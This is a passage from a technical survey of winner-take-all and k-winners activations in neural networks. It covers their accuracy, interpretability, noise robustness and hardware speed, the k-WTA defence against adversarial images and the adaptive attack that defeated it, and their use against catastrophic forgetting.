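The table gives percentage test errors on standard image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), house numbers (SVHN) and a set with few labelled examples (STL-10). The maxout and channel-out networks used dropout, and the LWTA networks did not.

| Task | LWTA | Maxout | Channel-out | Strong rival at the time |
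|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels as an unordered list | 1.28 | 0.94 | – | 1.05 (ReLU with dropout) |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.57 | 0.45 | – | 0.47 (stochastic pooling) |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 11.68 | 13.20 | 14.98 (tuned convolutional network) |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 38.57 | 36.59 | 42.51 (stochastic pooling) |
| SVHN | – | 2.47 | – | 2.68 (ReLU with dropout, shifted images) |
| STL-10 | – | – | 30.5 | 35.5 (hierarchical matching pursuit) |

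The LWTA network had an error of 1.28%, compared with 1.43% for a ReLU network without dropout and 1.30% for one with dropout in its hidden layers. In the convolutional network, only the last two hidden layers used LWTA, and the earlier layers used ReLU. Srivastava and colleagues also found that LWTA networks forgot less of an earlier task than ReLU networks did.

Better preprocessing and larger models account for part of maxout's lead on CIFAR-10. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave ReLU networks the same advantages, those networks also beat the previous record, but they came close to maxout only with about k times as many units and parameters, where k is the size of a maxout group.

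Channel-out's advantage over maxout is less certain. In Wang and JaJa's comparison on CIFAR-10, the two had almost the same accuracy (86.80% and 86.73%) with similar numbers of parameters. With the same number of linear units as channel-out, maxout reached only 84.35%, but it then had fewer weights because each maxout group outputs only one number. Wang and JaJa also randomly flipped the CIFAR-100 training images, which Goodfellow and colleagues did not report doing, and this may explain some of channel-out's gain on that dataset. In a series of smaller experiments, however, channel-out did overtake maxout as Wang and JaJa increased the number of classes.

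Maxout is still used occasionally. *DeepGESI* (2025), a small model that predicts how well people with hearing loss will understand speech, uses it because ReLU would discard information in negative values.

### What the pattern of winners contains

A layer of 500 pairs has 2^500 possible patterns of winners. Each pattern selects a different linear subnetwork, but the subnetworks share weights, since every unit belongs to half of them. Training on one image therefore also changes every other subnetwork that contains any of the units that won for that image.

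Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, tested how much information the pattern of active units contains without their values. For each image, they recorded a string of bits from the last hidden layer, with 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one. They then gave each test image the most common label among the training images with the most similar strings. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, this method made 154 errors for an LWTA network, compared with 142 for the network's normal output. For a maxout network, it made 131 errors, compared with 116. They also treated ReLU as a competition between each unit and the fixed value 0. For a ReLU network, the bit strings gave slightly fewer errors than the normal output, 158 compared with 161.

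The gap grew on harder tasks. For maxout networks on CIFAR-10, the error was 9.9% with the normal output and 11.4% with the bit strings. On CIFAR-100, it was 34.5% and 43.6%. Some of that difference comes from the method of comparing neighbours, which still had an error of 37.5% when it used the actual maxout values. The remaining six points come from information that is lost when only the winners' identities are kept. Two ReLU networks trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, also lost accuracy. The share of images whose correct class was missing from the top five guesses rose from 13.5% with the normal output to 20.4% with bit strings in the better network, and from 19.2% to 29.2% in the other.

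Training produces most of this organisation. The strings from the last hidden layer of an untrained ReLU network showed no visible grouping by digit, while those from a trained network formed ten clusters. The assignment also settled early. In the first few passes through the data, the average unit switched on or off for up to 20% of the images from one pass to the next, but this soon fell below 5%. In 2013 experiments, Srivastava and colleagues found that similar-looking digits such as 3 and 8 shared more winners than 1 and 2 did.

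These results suggest that single units in small groups are hard to interpret. Knowing which unit won in a pair gives at most one bit of information, and distinguishing ten equally common digits takes at least 3.3 bits, so the information about the digit must be spread over several groups. Such a combinatorial code is possible because the limit of one winner applies only within each group. In every pair, one unit also wins on at least half of all inputs, whereas the average unit in the top-k layers of Korznikov and colleagues is active on about 0.1% of them. A unit that is active half the time cannot mark a rare feature such as "text in German" just by being active, although an unusually large value might mark it.

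A unit may also win only because its rival scored even lower. In the last row of the first table above, A wins with a score of −1. The inputs on which A is active would then reveal as much about B's weights as about A's. In a maxout network, the next layer receives only the maximum, so it is more natural to interpret the group than its individual units.

### Drawing the winner at random

Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2018), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Deep Networks with Local Competition*, replaced the fixed rule with a lottery. If the units in a group have scores h_1, …, h_U, unit u wins with probability

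exp(h_u) / (exp(h_1) + … + exp(h_U)).

With scores of 3 and 1, the first unit wins 88% of the time. With scores of 2.1 and 1.9, it wins only 55% of the time, so a unit with a slightly lower score still gets used. A random draw has no useful gradient, so training replaced it with a smooth mixture of the units that comes close to a single winner. The training objective also penalises unequal winning probabilities, which should help keep every unit in use.

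On MNIST, networks with randomly drawn winners had an error of 1.31% with groups of two, compared with 1.38% for maxout and 1.60% for ReLU. With groups of four, their error was 1.34%, compared with 1.67% for maxout. After training, Panousis and colleagues chose the most probable winner instead of drawing one. They found that for any two digits, the most frequent winners coincided in fewer than half of the groups, and took this as evidence that the winners encode what distinguishes the digits. With groups of two, however, unrelated patterns of winners would also coincide in about half of the groups. The result shows that different digits activate largely different subnetworks, but it does not show what any single unit represents.

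Members of the same team later used random winners to defend against adversarial images, which are altered to fool a classifier. In *Local Competition and Uncertainty for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, Alexos, Panousis and Chatzis (2020) reported improvements over two earlier defences under three of five attacks on MNIST. *Continual Deep Learning on the Edge via Stochastic Local Competition among Subnetworks* (2024) describes a method that trains a small winning subnetwork for each new task, to save computation on small devices.

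*DISCOVER* (Panousis and Chatzis, 2023) applied the method to interpretability. It used the method in place of the usual activation function, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), in image transformers trained on ImageNet. The smaller model's accuracy was 72.2% with GELU, 72.5% with groups of two, 71.1% with groups of 16 and 70.5% with groups of 24, where only about 4% of the units are active. A convolutional network for recognising places lost more accuracy, falling from 52.3% to 49.5% with groups of eight.

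Each unit's description was the phrase whose CLIP scores on a set of images best matched the unit's activity on those images. CLIP is a model that scores how well a text fits an image. In the last block of the smaller transformer, the descriptions were somewhat closer to the names of the image classes with groups of 16 than with GELU. With a vocabulary of 20,000 common words, similarity rose from 0.613 to 0.646 on one measure and from 0.176 to 0.193 on another.

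In a second test, an average of 78.0% of units received exactly the right class name with GELU and 78.3% with groups of 16, but this test concerns the final classification layer, whose units do not compete. Panousis and Chatzis also highlight a gain of ten percentage points on one set of images. That gain is for a larger competitive transformer over a convolutional network, so it does not isolate the effect of competition.

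The clearest practical benefit is having fewer active units to inspect. With groups of 16, 48 of the 768 units in the last block (about 6%) are active for each image, compared with about 98% with GELU. The GELU figure somewhat overstates the difference because it includes the many small nonzero values that GELU produces from negative scores. The shorter list also isn't always clear. For one image, the strongest description from the model with groups of eight was "white fur under tail", and the second strongest was "a cucumber plant". The method assigns each unit the phrase that fits it best, even if the unit responds to several unrelated things.

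## k-winners networks with boosting for noise robustness

When all the units in a layer compete for the same k places, rather than in small groups that each have a winner, a few may win on almost every input. In *How Can We Be So Dense?*, Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) countered this by making it harder for frequent winners to win again. They worked at Numenta, a company that bases its software on theories of the brain, and wanted networks that could still recognise images and spoken words despite heavy noise.

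The network was ordinary except that a k-winners layer replaced ReLU and most of the weights into the hidden layer, chosen at random, stayed at zero throughout training.

### One pass through the layer

For each input, the layer first computes the usual weighted sum ŷ_i for every unit. It then calculates a boost factor,

b_i = exp(β(â − d_i)).

Here d_i is the unit's duty cycle, a running average of how often it has won. The target â is k/n, the duty cycle that all n units would have if they won equally often. The constant β sets the strength of boosting, and Ahmad and Scheinkman used 1.0 or 1.5. The k units with the largest products b_i ŷ_i win. Each winner outputs its original sum ŷ_i, without the boost, and the other units output zero. Finally, the layer updates every duty cycle:

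d_i ← (1 − α) d_i + α if unit i won, and d_i ← (1 − α) d_i if it lost.

Suppose the target duty cycle is 10%, β is 1.5 and two units compete for the last place. Unit A scores 1.2 and has won on 2% of recent inputs. Unit B scores 2.0 and has won on 40%. A's boost factor is exp(1.5 × 0.08), or about 1.13, and B's is exp(1.5 × −0.30), or about 0.64. Their boosted scores are 1.35 and 1.28, so A wins despite its lower original score. A outputs its original score of 1.2, and B outputs zero. With α = 0.001, A's duty cycle rises from 0.02 to about 0.021 and B's falls from 0.40 to 0.3996. Gradients reach only the winners, so of the two units, only A learns from this input.

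The formula holds back frequent winners much more than it helps the others. At these settings, it multiplies the score of a unit that never wins by at most exp(0.15), or 1.16, and the score of a unit that always wins by 0.26. A factor above 1 also makes a negative score more negative, so boosting cannot help a unit whose scores are all below zero. Boosting is therefore a milder remedy for dead units than Rumelhart and Zipser's adjustable thresholds, which could keep falling until a unit won.

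The exponential formula comes from Numenta's earlier model of sparse coding in the neocortex. According to a forum post, *Introduce new spatial pooler boosting rule (breaking change)*, the formula replaced a rule with abrupt steps that often caused instability. The 2019 paper does not give a value for α, but Numenta's code, nupic.torch, averages over 1,000 inputs by default. In convolutional layers, each filter applies the same weights at every position in the image and has a single duty cycle. Ahmad and Scheinkman started training with batches of about four examples so that the duty cycles would settle quickly. After training, they let 50% more units win, which slightly improved accuracy.

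### Why sparse patterns rarely match by chance

The case for robustness treats each unit as a detector for a stored pattern, given by its nonzero weights. The unit should respond to a damaged version of its pattern and ignore unrelated ones. Ahmad and Scheinkman first simplify both weights and inputs to zeros and ones. If the stored pattern has s ones among n positions, and a random input has a ones, the probability that they share at least θ ones is

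P = Σ C(s, b) × C(n − s, a − b) / C(n, a), summed over b from θ to s,

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a positions out of n. The first factor counts the ways to pick b of the stored ones. The second counts the ways to place the input's remaining ones elsewhere, and the denominator counts all possible inputs.

In their example, the stored pattern has 24 ones and the threshold is 12, so the unit still responds if noise removes half of the ones. A random input with 24 ones among 1,000 positions has on average only about 0.6 ones in common with the pattern, and the formula gives a probability of about 3.3 × 10^−15 that they share 12 or more. With 200 positions, the probability is about 5.7 × 10^−7. If half of the input's positions are ones, the probability is about 58% at any width. Chance matches are therefore rare only when the layer is both wide and sparsely active.

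The formula assumes that every input with *a* ones is equally likely. Ahmad and Scheinkman point out that if a network mostly sees ten different patterns, the rate of false matches will be around 10%, however wide the layer is. They therefore use boosting, because using the units equally brings the patterns closer to a uniform distribution. For real-valued weights and activations they relied on simulations, which showed a similar exponential fall in false matches as long as the two had comparable scales. When the activations were much larger than the weights, false matches became far more common, because a few shared positions could be enough to pass the threshold.

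The argument also depends on enough of the pattern surviving the noise. Noisy pixels change the units' scores before the winners are chosen, so units near the threshold can enter or leave the winning set. The formula gives the amount of change in the pattern that the next layer can tolerate, but it does not predict how many winners will change.

The argument relies on a combinatorial code, in which a pattern can lose half of its units because no single unit is essential. If one unit alone marked a feature, losing that unit would erase the feature. Boosting also works against units that represent rare features. If a feature occurs in 1% of inputs and the target duty cycle is 10%, a unit that responds only to that feature falls below the target, so boosting helps it win on inputs without the feature, where its activity would mean something else.

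### Digits and spoken words under noise

Ahmad and Scheinkman first tested their networks on MNIST's handwritten digits. Each network had one or two convolutional layers, then a hidden layer and a linear output layer. In the sparse networks, all but the output layer used k-winners. Only 30% of the weights into the hidden layer were nonzero, but the convolutional filters kept all their weights. Ahmad and Scheinkman added noise by setting randomly chosen pixels to a nearly white value, at 11 levels from 0% to 50% of the pixels. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy over these levels, calculated from their counts of correct answers.

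| Network | Filters | Hidden units | Share of units active, by layer | Accuracy without noise | Average over noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one convolutional layer | 30 | 1,000 | ReLU | 99.1% | 67.8% |
| Sparse, one convolutional layer | 30 | 150 | 9.3%, 33.3% | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| Dense, two convolutional layers | 30, 30 | 1,000 | ReLU | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| Sparse, two convolutional layers | 32, 64 | 700 | 8.7%, 29.3%, 14.3% | 99.1% | 94.3% |

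With two convolutional layers, the sparse network made about half as many errors as the dense one in the noise tests, but was 0.2 percentage points less accurate on clean images. The sparse network also had about twice as many filters in its second layer, so competition may not explain the whole difference. Adding a second convolutional layer raised the dense network's average by 20 points, so the result depends heavily on the architecture.

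The speech experiment compared a dense and a sparse network of equal size on recognising the spoken digits "zero" to "nine" in one-second recordings from the Google Speech Commands dataset. Each network had two convolutional layers of 64 filters and a hidden layer of 1,000 units. In the sparse network, 9.5%, 12.5% and 10% of the units were active in the three layers, and 40% of the hidden layer's weights were nonzero. Ahmad and Scheinkman blended each test recording with white noise, again at 11 levels up to 50%.

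| Network | Accuracy without noise | Correct answers over all noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 96.4% | 8,730 |
| Dense, 50% dropout | 95.7% | 7,681 |
| Sparse | 96.7% | 11,233 |
| Sparser: 1,500 hidden units, 6.7% active, 10% of weights | 96.6% | 10,752 |

The sparse network gave 29% more correct answers than the dense one, with no loss of accuracy on clean recordings. Dropout made the dense network worse. On MNIST, carefully tuned dropout sometimes helped dense networks slightly, but even at the best setting they remained well behind the sparse ones. Dropout consistently lowered the accuracy of the sparse networks.

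### Separating weights, activations and boosting

Ahmad and Scheinkman also trained variants of the larger MNIST network. Four of the networks have the same k-winners convolutional layers and differ mainly in the hidden layer above them. Comparing these four shows the effect of using sparse weights and sparse activations in that layer, together or separately. The figures are again averages over the noise levels.

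| Hidden layer | All weights | Sparse weights |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 1,000 units | 93.0% | 64.2% |
| k-winners, 700 units | 91.2% | 94.3% |

Neither change helped the hidden layer by itself. Sparse weights with ReLU produced the worst network in the study, although its accuracy on clean images was 98.9%. The paper gives that network's share of nonzero weights as 0.3% in one place and 30% in another, and the lower figure would make it an extreme case. The two networks in the left column have no sparse weights anywhere, yet both did better than the dense network's 88.2%. Sparse activations therefore seem to help without sparse weights, but these networks also had more filters than the dense one.

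The evidence that sparse weights alone improve noise robustness is weaker. Bain (2022), in *The Role Of Biology In Deep Learning*, pruned ReLU networks to 30% or 3% of their weights and added the same kind of pixel noise to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. No level of pruning was consistently more robust, and Bain suggested that the earlier benefit had come from sparse activations or from combining them with sparse weights. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found somewhat more support for sparse weights in networks that learn by trial and error, mostly to play games. Under heavy noise, networks trained with one sparse method beat dense networks in every environment when they had a tenth of the usual number of weights, but the results were mixed when they had half.

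The published experiments used boosting in every sparse network, so they do not show what it contributes. A user called marty1885 reported a test of this on Numenta's forum, in a thread also titled *How Can We Be So Dense?*. At a middle level of Gaussian noise, a plain MNIST network was 85.6% accurate. A k-winners network was 57.4% accurate without boosting and 92.7% with it. This suggests that competition without boosting can make a network less robust, perhaps because the network ends up using too few of its units. The experiment was informal, however, and the same user later reported that dropout could protect an MNIST network equally well, although dropout had reached only 71.8% in the earlier comparison.

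### Later tests on larger networks

The gains have been smaller on harder images. Ahmad and Scheinkman reported improved robustness on CIFAR-10 in a workshop version of the paper, *How Can We Be So Dense? The Robustness of Highly Sparse Representations*. The forum user tried a deeper network on the same dataset and found a benefit of only about 2% against both noise and adversarial attacks.

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reported a larger test, which added a top-k step after the activation function in an image transformer trained on ImageNet. With k = 128, accuracy on clean images was 74.83%, compared with 74.85% for the ordinary transformer. The table shows the average accuracy over five severities of each kind of noise.

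| Noise added to test images | Ordinary transformer | Top-k, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 39.5% | 42.3% |
| Impulse | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| Shot | 38.6% | 40.7% |

This comparison changes only the activations, without retuning the training settings, and clean accuracy is equal, so it is better evidence than the MNIST variants that competition has a separate effect. The gain is modest, at two to three points, and more than half of the noisy images are still misclassified. The top-k transformer was also more robust to wrong training labels. When 80% of the labels were random, it reached 30.8% accuracy, compared with 25.4% for the ordinary transformer.

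Other forms of competition have had similar effects. *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* (2022) let large activations suppress smaller ones without fixing the number of winners, and also changed the training objective. The resulting CIFAR-10 network was more robust to noise and adversarial perturbations, although it had seen neither in training. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) use a fixed rule by which neighbouring values regulate each unit, and report better resistance to pixel noise but somewhat lower accuracy on clean inputs. Conversely, Bricken and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, found that training on noisy inputs makes units fire sparsely without imposed competition. Most of these results concern random noise, which is a weaker challenge than an adversarial perturbation.

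### Turning zeros into speed

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) notes that much of the research on k-winners layers has aimed at efficiency. Multiplications by zero can be skipped, so if one weight in ten and one activation in ten are nonzero, only about one product in a hundred has to be computed. Ahmad and Scheinkman's sparse speech network needed a twentieth as many nonzero multiplications into its hidden layer as the dense network, but it ran no faster because standard software could not take advantage of the scattered zeros.

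In *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One*, Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad (2021) solved part of this problem by choosing which weights are zero. If five filters each have 80% of their weights at zero, and no two have a nonzero weight in the same position, they fit together into one full filter. The chip selects the winning activations, multiplies each by the combined filter's weights at its position, and adds each product to the total for the filter that the weight came from. The nonzero weights can otherwise go anywhere, and Hunter and colleagues found that the restriction did not reduce accuracy.

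Finding the winners also takes time. In the hidden layer, the chip avoids sorting by using 8-bit scores, which have only 256 possible values. It counts the units with each value, then adds the counts from the highest value down until the total reaches k. The value where it stops is the threshold. In the convolutional layers, the 64 filters at each position compete only with each other.

The sparse speech network had about 128,000 nonzero weights, compared with 2.5 million in the dense version, and 10% to 12% of its units were active. Both versions were between 96.4% and 96.9% accurate. The table shows their speed on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured for a particular task.

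| Version | Words per second, one network | Words per second, full chip |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 3,049 | 12,195 (4 copies) |
| Sparse weights | 35,714 | 689,655 (24 copies) |
| Sparse weights and activations | 102,564 | 1,369,863 (20 copies) |

The full chip was therefore 112 times faster with both kinds of sparsity, and it processed about 113 times as many words per unit of energy, assuming maximum power use. Most of the speedup came from sparse weights. Adding sparse activations made a single network 2.9 times faster but only doubled the output of the full chip, because the circuits that route the activations take up space, so fewer copies of the network fit. The dense network also ran on the manufacturer's general-purpose software, while Hunter and colleagues designed circuits specifically for the sparse ones, so the factor of 112 does not measure the effect of sparsity alone. On an ordinary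 processor, the best software they tried ran the sparse-weight network only three times faster than the dense one, and none of the software could exploit sparse weights and sparse activations together.

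## k-winners as a defence against adversarial images

Random noise is a mild test because most of its effects cancel out. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If each number moves up or down by 0.031 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.017. If an attacker instead moves each number in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the changes add up and the score rises by 0.95, about 55 times as much. An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered in this way to make the network misclassify it, with changes so small that a person would hardly notice them.

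The two kinds of test are also scored differently. A noise test measures accuracy at randomly drawn points around an image, whereas a network passes an adversarial test only if the attacker finds no misclassified point within the permitted range. A network can therefore classify almost every point near an image correctly and still fail the adversarial test, so the noise experiments with k-winners networks do not show how well those networks would withstand an attack.

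Most attacks find the harmful direction with the gradient, as training does, but they change the image instead of the weights. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step

x ← clip(x + α × sign(∇L(x, y))),

where L is the network's error on image x with correct label y, and α is the step size. The clip operation keeps every number within a distance ε of its original value. The attack is "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows the network's structure and weights.

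### Making the gradient useless

Xiao and colleagues aimed to make adversarial images "evasive rather than eliminated". They replaced every ReLU in an image classifier with a k-WTA activation that keeps the same fraction γ of the activations in each layer. In a convolutional layer, the outputs of all filters at all positions are ranked together. Because the network's output jumps whenever the winners change, they expected the gradient at an image to be of little use for predicting the output for nearby images.

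Earlier defences had hidden the gradient by adding randomness or by rounding the input. Attackers got around the randomness by averaging over many trials, and around the rounding by substituting a smooth function when calculating the gradient. Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth substitute for a k-WTA network, where a small change of winners in an early layer can reorganise the winners in all later ones. In their preprint, they predicted that any attack based on estimating the gradient would fail because the errors would build up from layer to layer. They left this prediction out of the 2020 conference version.

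### How dense the jumps are

Their main theorem concerns a single layer with m inputs and l units. It assumes that the biases are zero, that γ is below 0.48, and that the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, as they might be before training. Multiplying the input x by a positive number rescales all the scores and leaves the winners unchanged, so only the part of a perturbation perpendicular to x matters. Call this part Δ. If

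l ≥ C × (m / (γβ)) × log(m / (γβ))

for a sufficiently large constant C, then with high probability the winners change for every perturbation with ‖Δ‖² / ‖x‖² ≥ β. A wider layer therefore needs a smaller perturbation to change its winners.

The theorem requires layers far wider than those in real networks. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, m is 3,072. If every number changes by 0.031 and a typical value is 0.5, β is at most about 0.004. With γ = 0.1, the formula then requires more than 100 million units even if C is only 1, while the widest layers of the ResNet-18 they tested have about 65,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their plots do show frequent jumps in trained networks. A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns which units win, not which class the network predicts, so it does not rule out a misclassified image on the other side of a jump.

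The theorem also suggests that a smaller γ makes the jumps rarer but larger. In experiments, lowering γ to about 0.1 raised accuracy under attack and had little effect on clean images. Below that, both accuracies fell sharply.

The output also jumps as the weights change, which could have disrupted training. According to a second theorem, different training images have no winners in common if the layer is wide enough, so training can adjust the output for one image without disturbing the others. The formal version keeps k fixed as the layer grows. If k is instead a fixed share of the layer, with γ = 0.1, at most ten images can have separate winners, so the theorem cannot literally describe the networks in the experiments. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the sets overlap in practice, but add that the training error is summed over many images, which makes the jump from any single image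 negligible.

In practice, the networks needed special treatment during training only when γ was small. To reach γ = 0.1 with ordinary training, Xiao and colleagues trained at 0.2 for 50 passes through the data, then lowered γ by 0.005 every two passes.

### The reported robustness

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the house-number images of SVHN. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under four gradient-based attacks: PGD with 40 steps, a variant with momentum, DeepFool, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The limit ε was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN. In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked images generated during training. TRADES is a variant that balances clean and robust accuracy.

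| Training | Activation | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | SVHN, clean | SVHN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% | 92.6% | 10.2% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | 84.2% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% | 79.9% | 56.9% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% | 84.7% | 47.4% |
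| TRADES | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 76.6% | 55.0% | 81.6% | 58.3% |

k-WTA raised robust accuracy in every comparison, at a cost of two to five points on clean images. It also did better than LWTA with the same share of active units, which reached 82.8% clean and 3.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training.

If a defence only hides the gradient, attacks that do not use the target's gradient may do better than those that do. To check for this, Xiao and colleagues built adversarial images on a second, independently trained copy of the network and tried them on the first. The adversarially trained k-WTA network kept 67.2% accuracy, well above the 50.7% in the table, so the gradient-based attacks still appeared to be stronger.

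### An attack that averages over the jumps

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested 13 published defences, including k-WTA, with attacks adapted to each, and circumvented all of them. They chose k-WTA because it deliberately broke the gradient, a strategy that earlier work had argued was fundamentally flawed.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" criticises the transfer test as unconvincing. Two networks trained from different starting weights can differ greatly internally, so images that fool one often fail on the other. The original evaluation did not include attacks that query the target network itself and use only its outputs. It also ran its attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and did not repeat them.

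Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps on the released CIFAR-10 networks. The error fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. When they plotted the error along a random direction, it stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level and stayed constant again, even for changes of less than 0.1%. The gradient was correct on each plateau but gave no information about the jumps.

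For example, suppose the error falls with a slope of −2 between jumps but jumps up by 0.1 at every multiple of 0.01. Over each distance of 0.01 it falls by 0.02 and rises by 0.1, so its overall slope is +8. The gradient is −2 wherever it exists, so an attacker who follows it moves the wrong way. The error differs by 0.48 between two points 0.06 apart, and dividing by the distance gives the correct overall slope of 8.

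The successful attack applied this idea in all 3,072 dimensions. In its usual form, such an estimate is

g(x) = (1 / (σ²M)) × Σ [L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] δ,

where the sum runs over M/2 random perturbations δ, whose entries have standard deviation σ. Directions that raise the error get a positive weight, and the effects of individual jumps average out. Tramèr and colleagues used M = 20,000 and σ = 8/255, which is also the largest change they allowed in any pixel value. Their printed formula averages gradients instead, which would still give −2 in the simple case. But their text proposes comparing outputs, and a tutorial that reimplements the attack, SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, describes it in the same way.

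| k-WTA network, γ = 0.1 | Robust accuracy claimed | Accuracy after the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.0% (50.7% in the original table) | 0.16% |

Adversarial images still existed within the permitted range, but k-WTA had made them harder to find with gradient-based search, a failure that researchers call gradient masking. The attack overcomes this by averaging over many altered copies of one image, which smooths the jumps that k-WTA creates. k-WTA networks can be trained for a similar reason, because adding up the errors of many images also smooths the jumps.

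k-WTA also undid the benefit of adversarial training. That method works only if the attack used in training finds images that really fool the network. Xiao and colleagues had used PGD with eight steps, which the jumps misled, so the network did not learn to resist stronger attacks. The ReLU network with the same training had 43.6% robust accuracy in their own tests, and its gradient was not masked by jumps of this kind.

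### Signs of a masked gradient

*AutoAttack*, a standard set of attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), would have exposed much of the problem. It combines three gradient-based attacks with Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack. The table compares a k-WTA network with a conventional adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, with nearly equal limits on the perturbation.

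| Accuracy | k-WTA | Conventional adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.28% | 87.14% |
| Two versions of PGD | 39.99%, 32.34% | 44.75%, 44.28% |
| FAB, a search for the smallest perturbation | 79.28% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 20.44% | 53.10% |
| All four combined | 18.50% | 44.04% |
| Originally reported | 52.4% | 47.04% |

Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks against the conventional network but by far the strongest against k-WTA. FAB did not fool the k-WTA network on any additional image. This reversal is a warning sign that did not show up in the transfer test. Square Attack also used at most 5,000 evaluations per image, compared with about two million for the adapted attack, which weakens the argument that k-WTA at least makes adversarial images take a lot of computation to find.

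Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed checks that can catch such problems earlier. One check draws 100 points within 0.001 of an image and gives a warning if the error changes by 10% or more on average. They also found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image it tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. One of the libraries was Foolbox, which Xiao and colleagues had used. If their version had the same fault, it would have inflated the measured robustness of k-WTA in particular, because the attack's chance successes could disappear at the next jump.

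### The reply and later defences

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all 13 defences before publication. One team did not respond, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng do not seem to have published a separate reply. The re-evaluation does not rule out competition as a useful defence. Tramèr and colleagues write that some versions of the techniques they tested may improve robustness, but that showing this would take a strong adaptive evaluation.

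Few defences of any kind have passed that test. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) names adversarial training as one of the few that have kept any advantage, though it performs poorly. Researchers have continued to make the same mistakes. Carlini's *yet another broken defense* (2024) describes a defence accepted at a leading security conference whose accuracy fell to 0% once he corrected one line of its evaluation code.

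The stochastic LWTA defence of Alexos and colleagues hides the gradient differently, whether or not it also removes adversarial images. The network picks its winners at random even after training, so the gradient varies from one run to the next. Attackers normally get around this by averaging the gradient over many runs, but none of the five attacks that Alexos and colleagues list is designed to do so. Two of the five rely on random changes to the image, which test robustness to noise more than resistance to an attacker. The network's output layer also uses error-correcting codes taken from another of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. That defence's gradients were numerically unstable because its final step took the logarithm of an exponential, and removing this redundant step was enough to defeat the defence.

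## Sparse competition and catastrophic forgetting

The choice of winners also determines which weights an input can change during training. If two tasks activated entirely different units, a top-k layer could learn the second task without altering the weights it used for the first. Several research groups have therefore tried competition as a remedy for catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989. It arises because gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce the error on the current examples only, even if performance on earlier examples still depends on those weights. A common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, but this takes storage and extra training.

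### How much two sets of winners overlap

Suppose two inputs each activate k of a layer's n units, chosen independently at random. Each winner for the first input has a probability of k/n of also winning for the second, so on average the two sets share

k × k/n = k²/n

units. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, this is 0.1, and about 90% of such pairs of inputs share no unit at all. With 500 of the 1,000 units active, the two sets would share 250.

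A task consists of many inputs, however. If each of 10,000 images activated a random set of 10 units out of 1,000, every unit would win on about 100 images, so a second task of that size would change the weights of every unit. Low overlap between individual inputs therefore doesn't prevent forgetting unless the inputs within each task share winners that other tasks don't use. This can happen because similar inputs tend to have the same winners, but related tasks will then share units too. Training on the second task can build on what those units learned from the first or overwrite it.

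### Sharpening the active units

French argued in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991) that forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between representations. To measure the overlap of two activation patterns, he took the smaller of each unit's two activations and averaged these values over the layer. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

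To reduce the overlap, French moved the activations of the k most active units a fifth of the way towards 1 and all the others a fifth of the way towards 0. He then treated the difference between the original and adjusted activations as an error and changed the incoming weights to reduce it. The competition is gradual because the losing units keep small values.

French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations, taught it a twelfth, and counted the training cycles it needed to relearn one of the first eleven. The average was 330 cycles with standard training, 81 with one sharpened unit, 53 with two, 175 with three and 326 with four. He suggested sharpening k units, where k is the smallest number that gives more possible sets of winners than there are inputs. Eight units form only 8 sets of one but 28 sets of two, which fits the finding that relearning was fastest with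 two. However, the experiment measured how quickly the network relearned, and the network did very badly on the old association when first tested.

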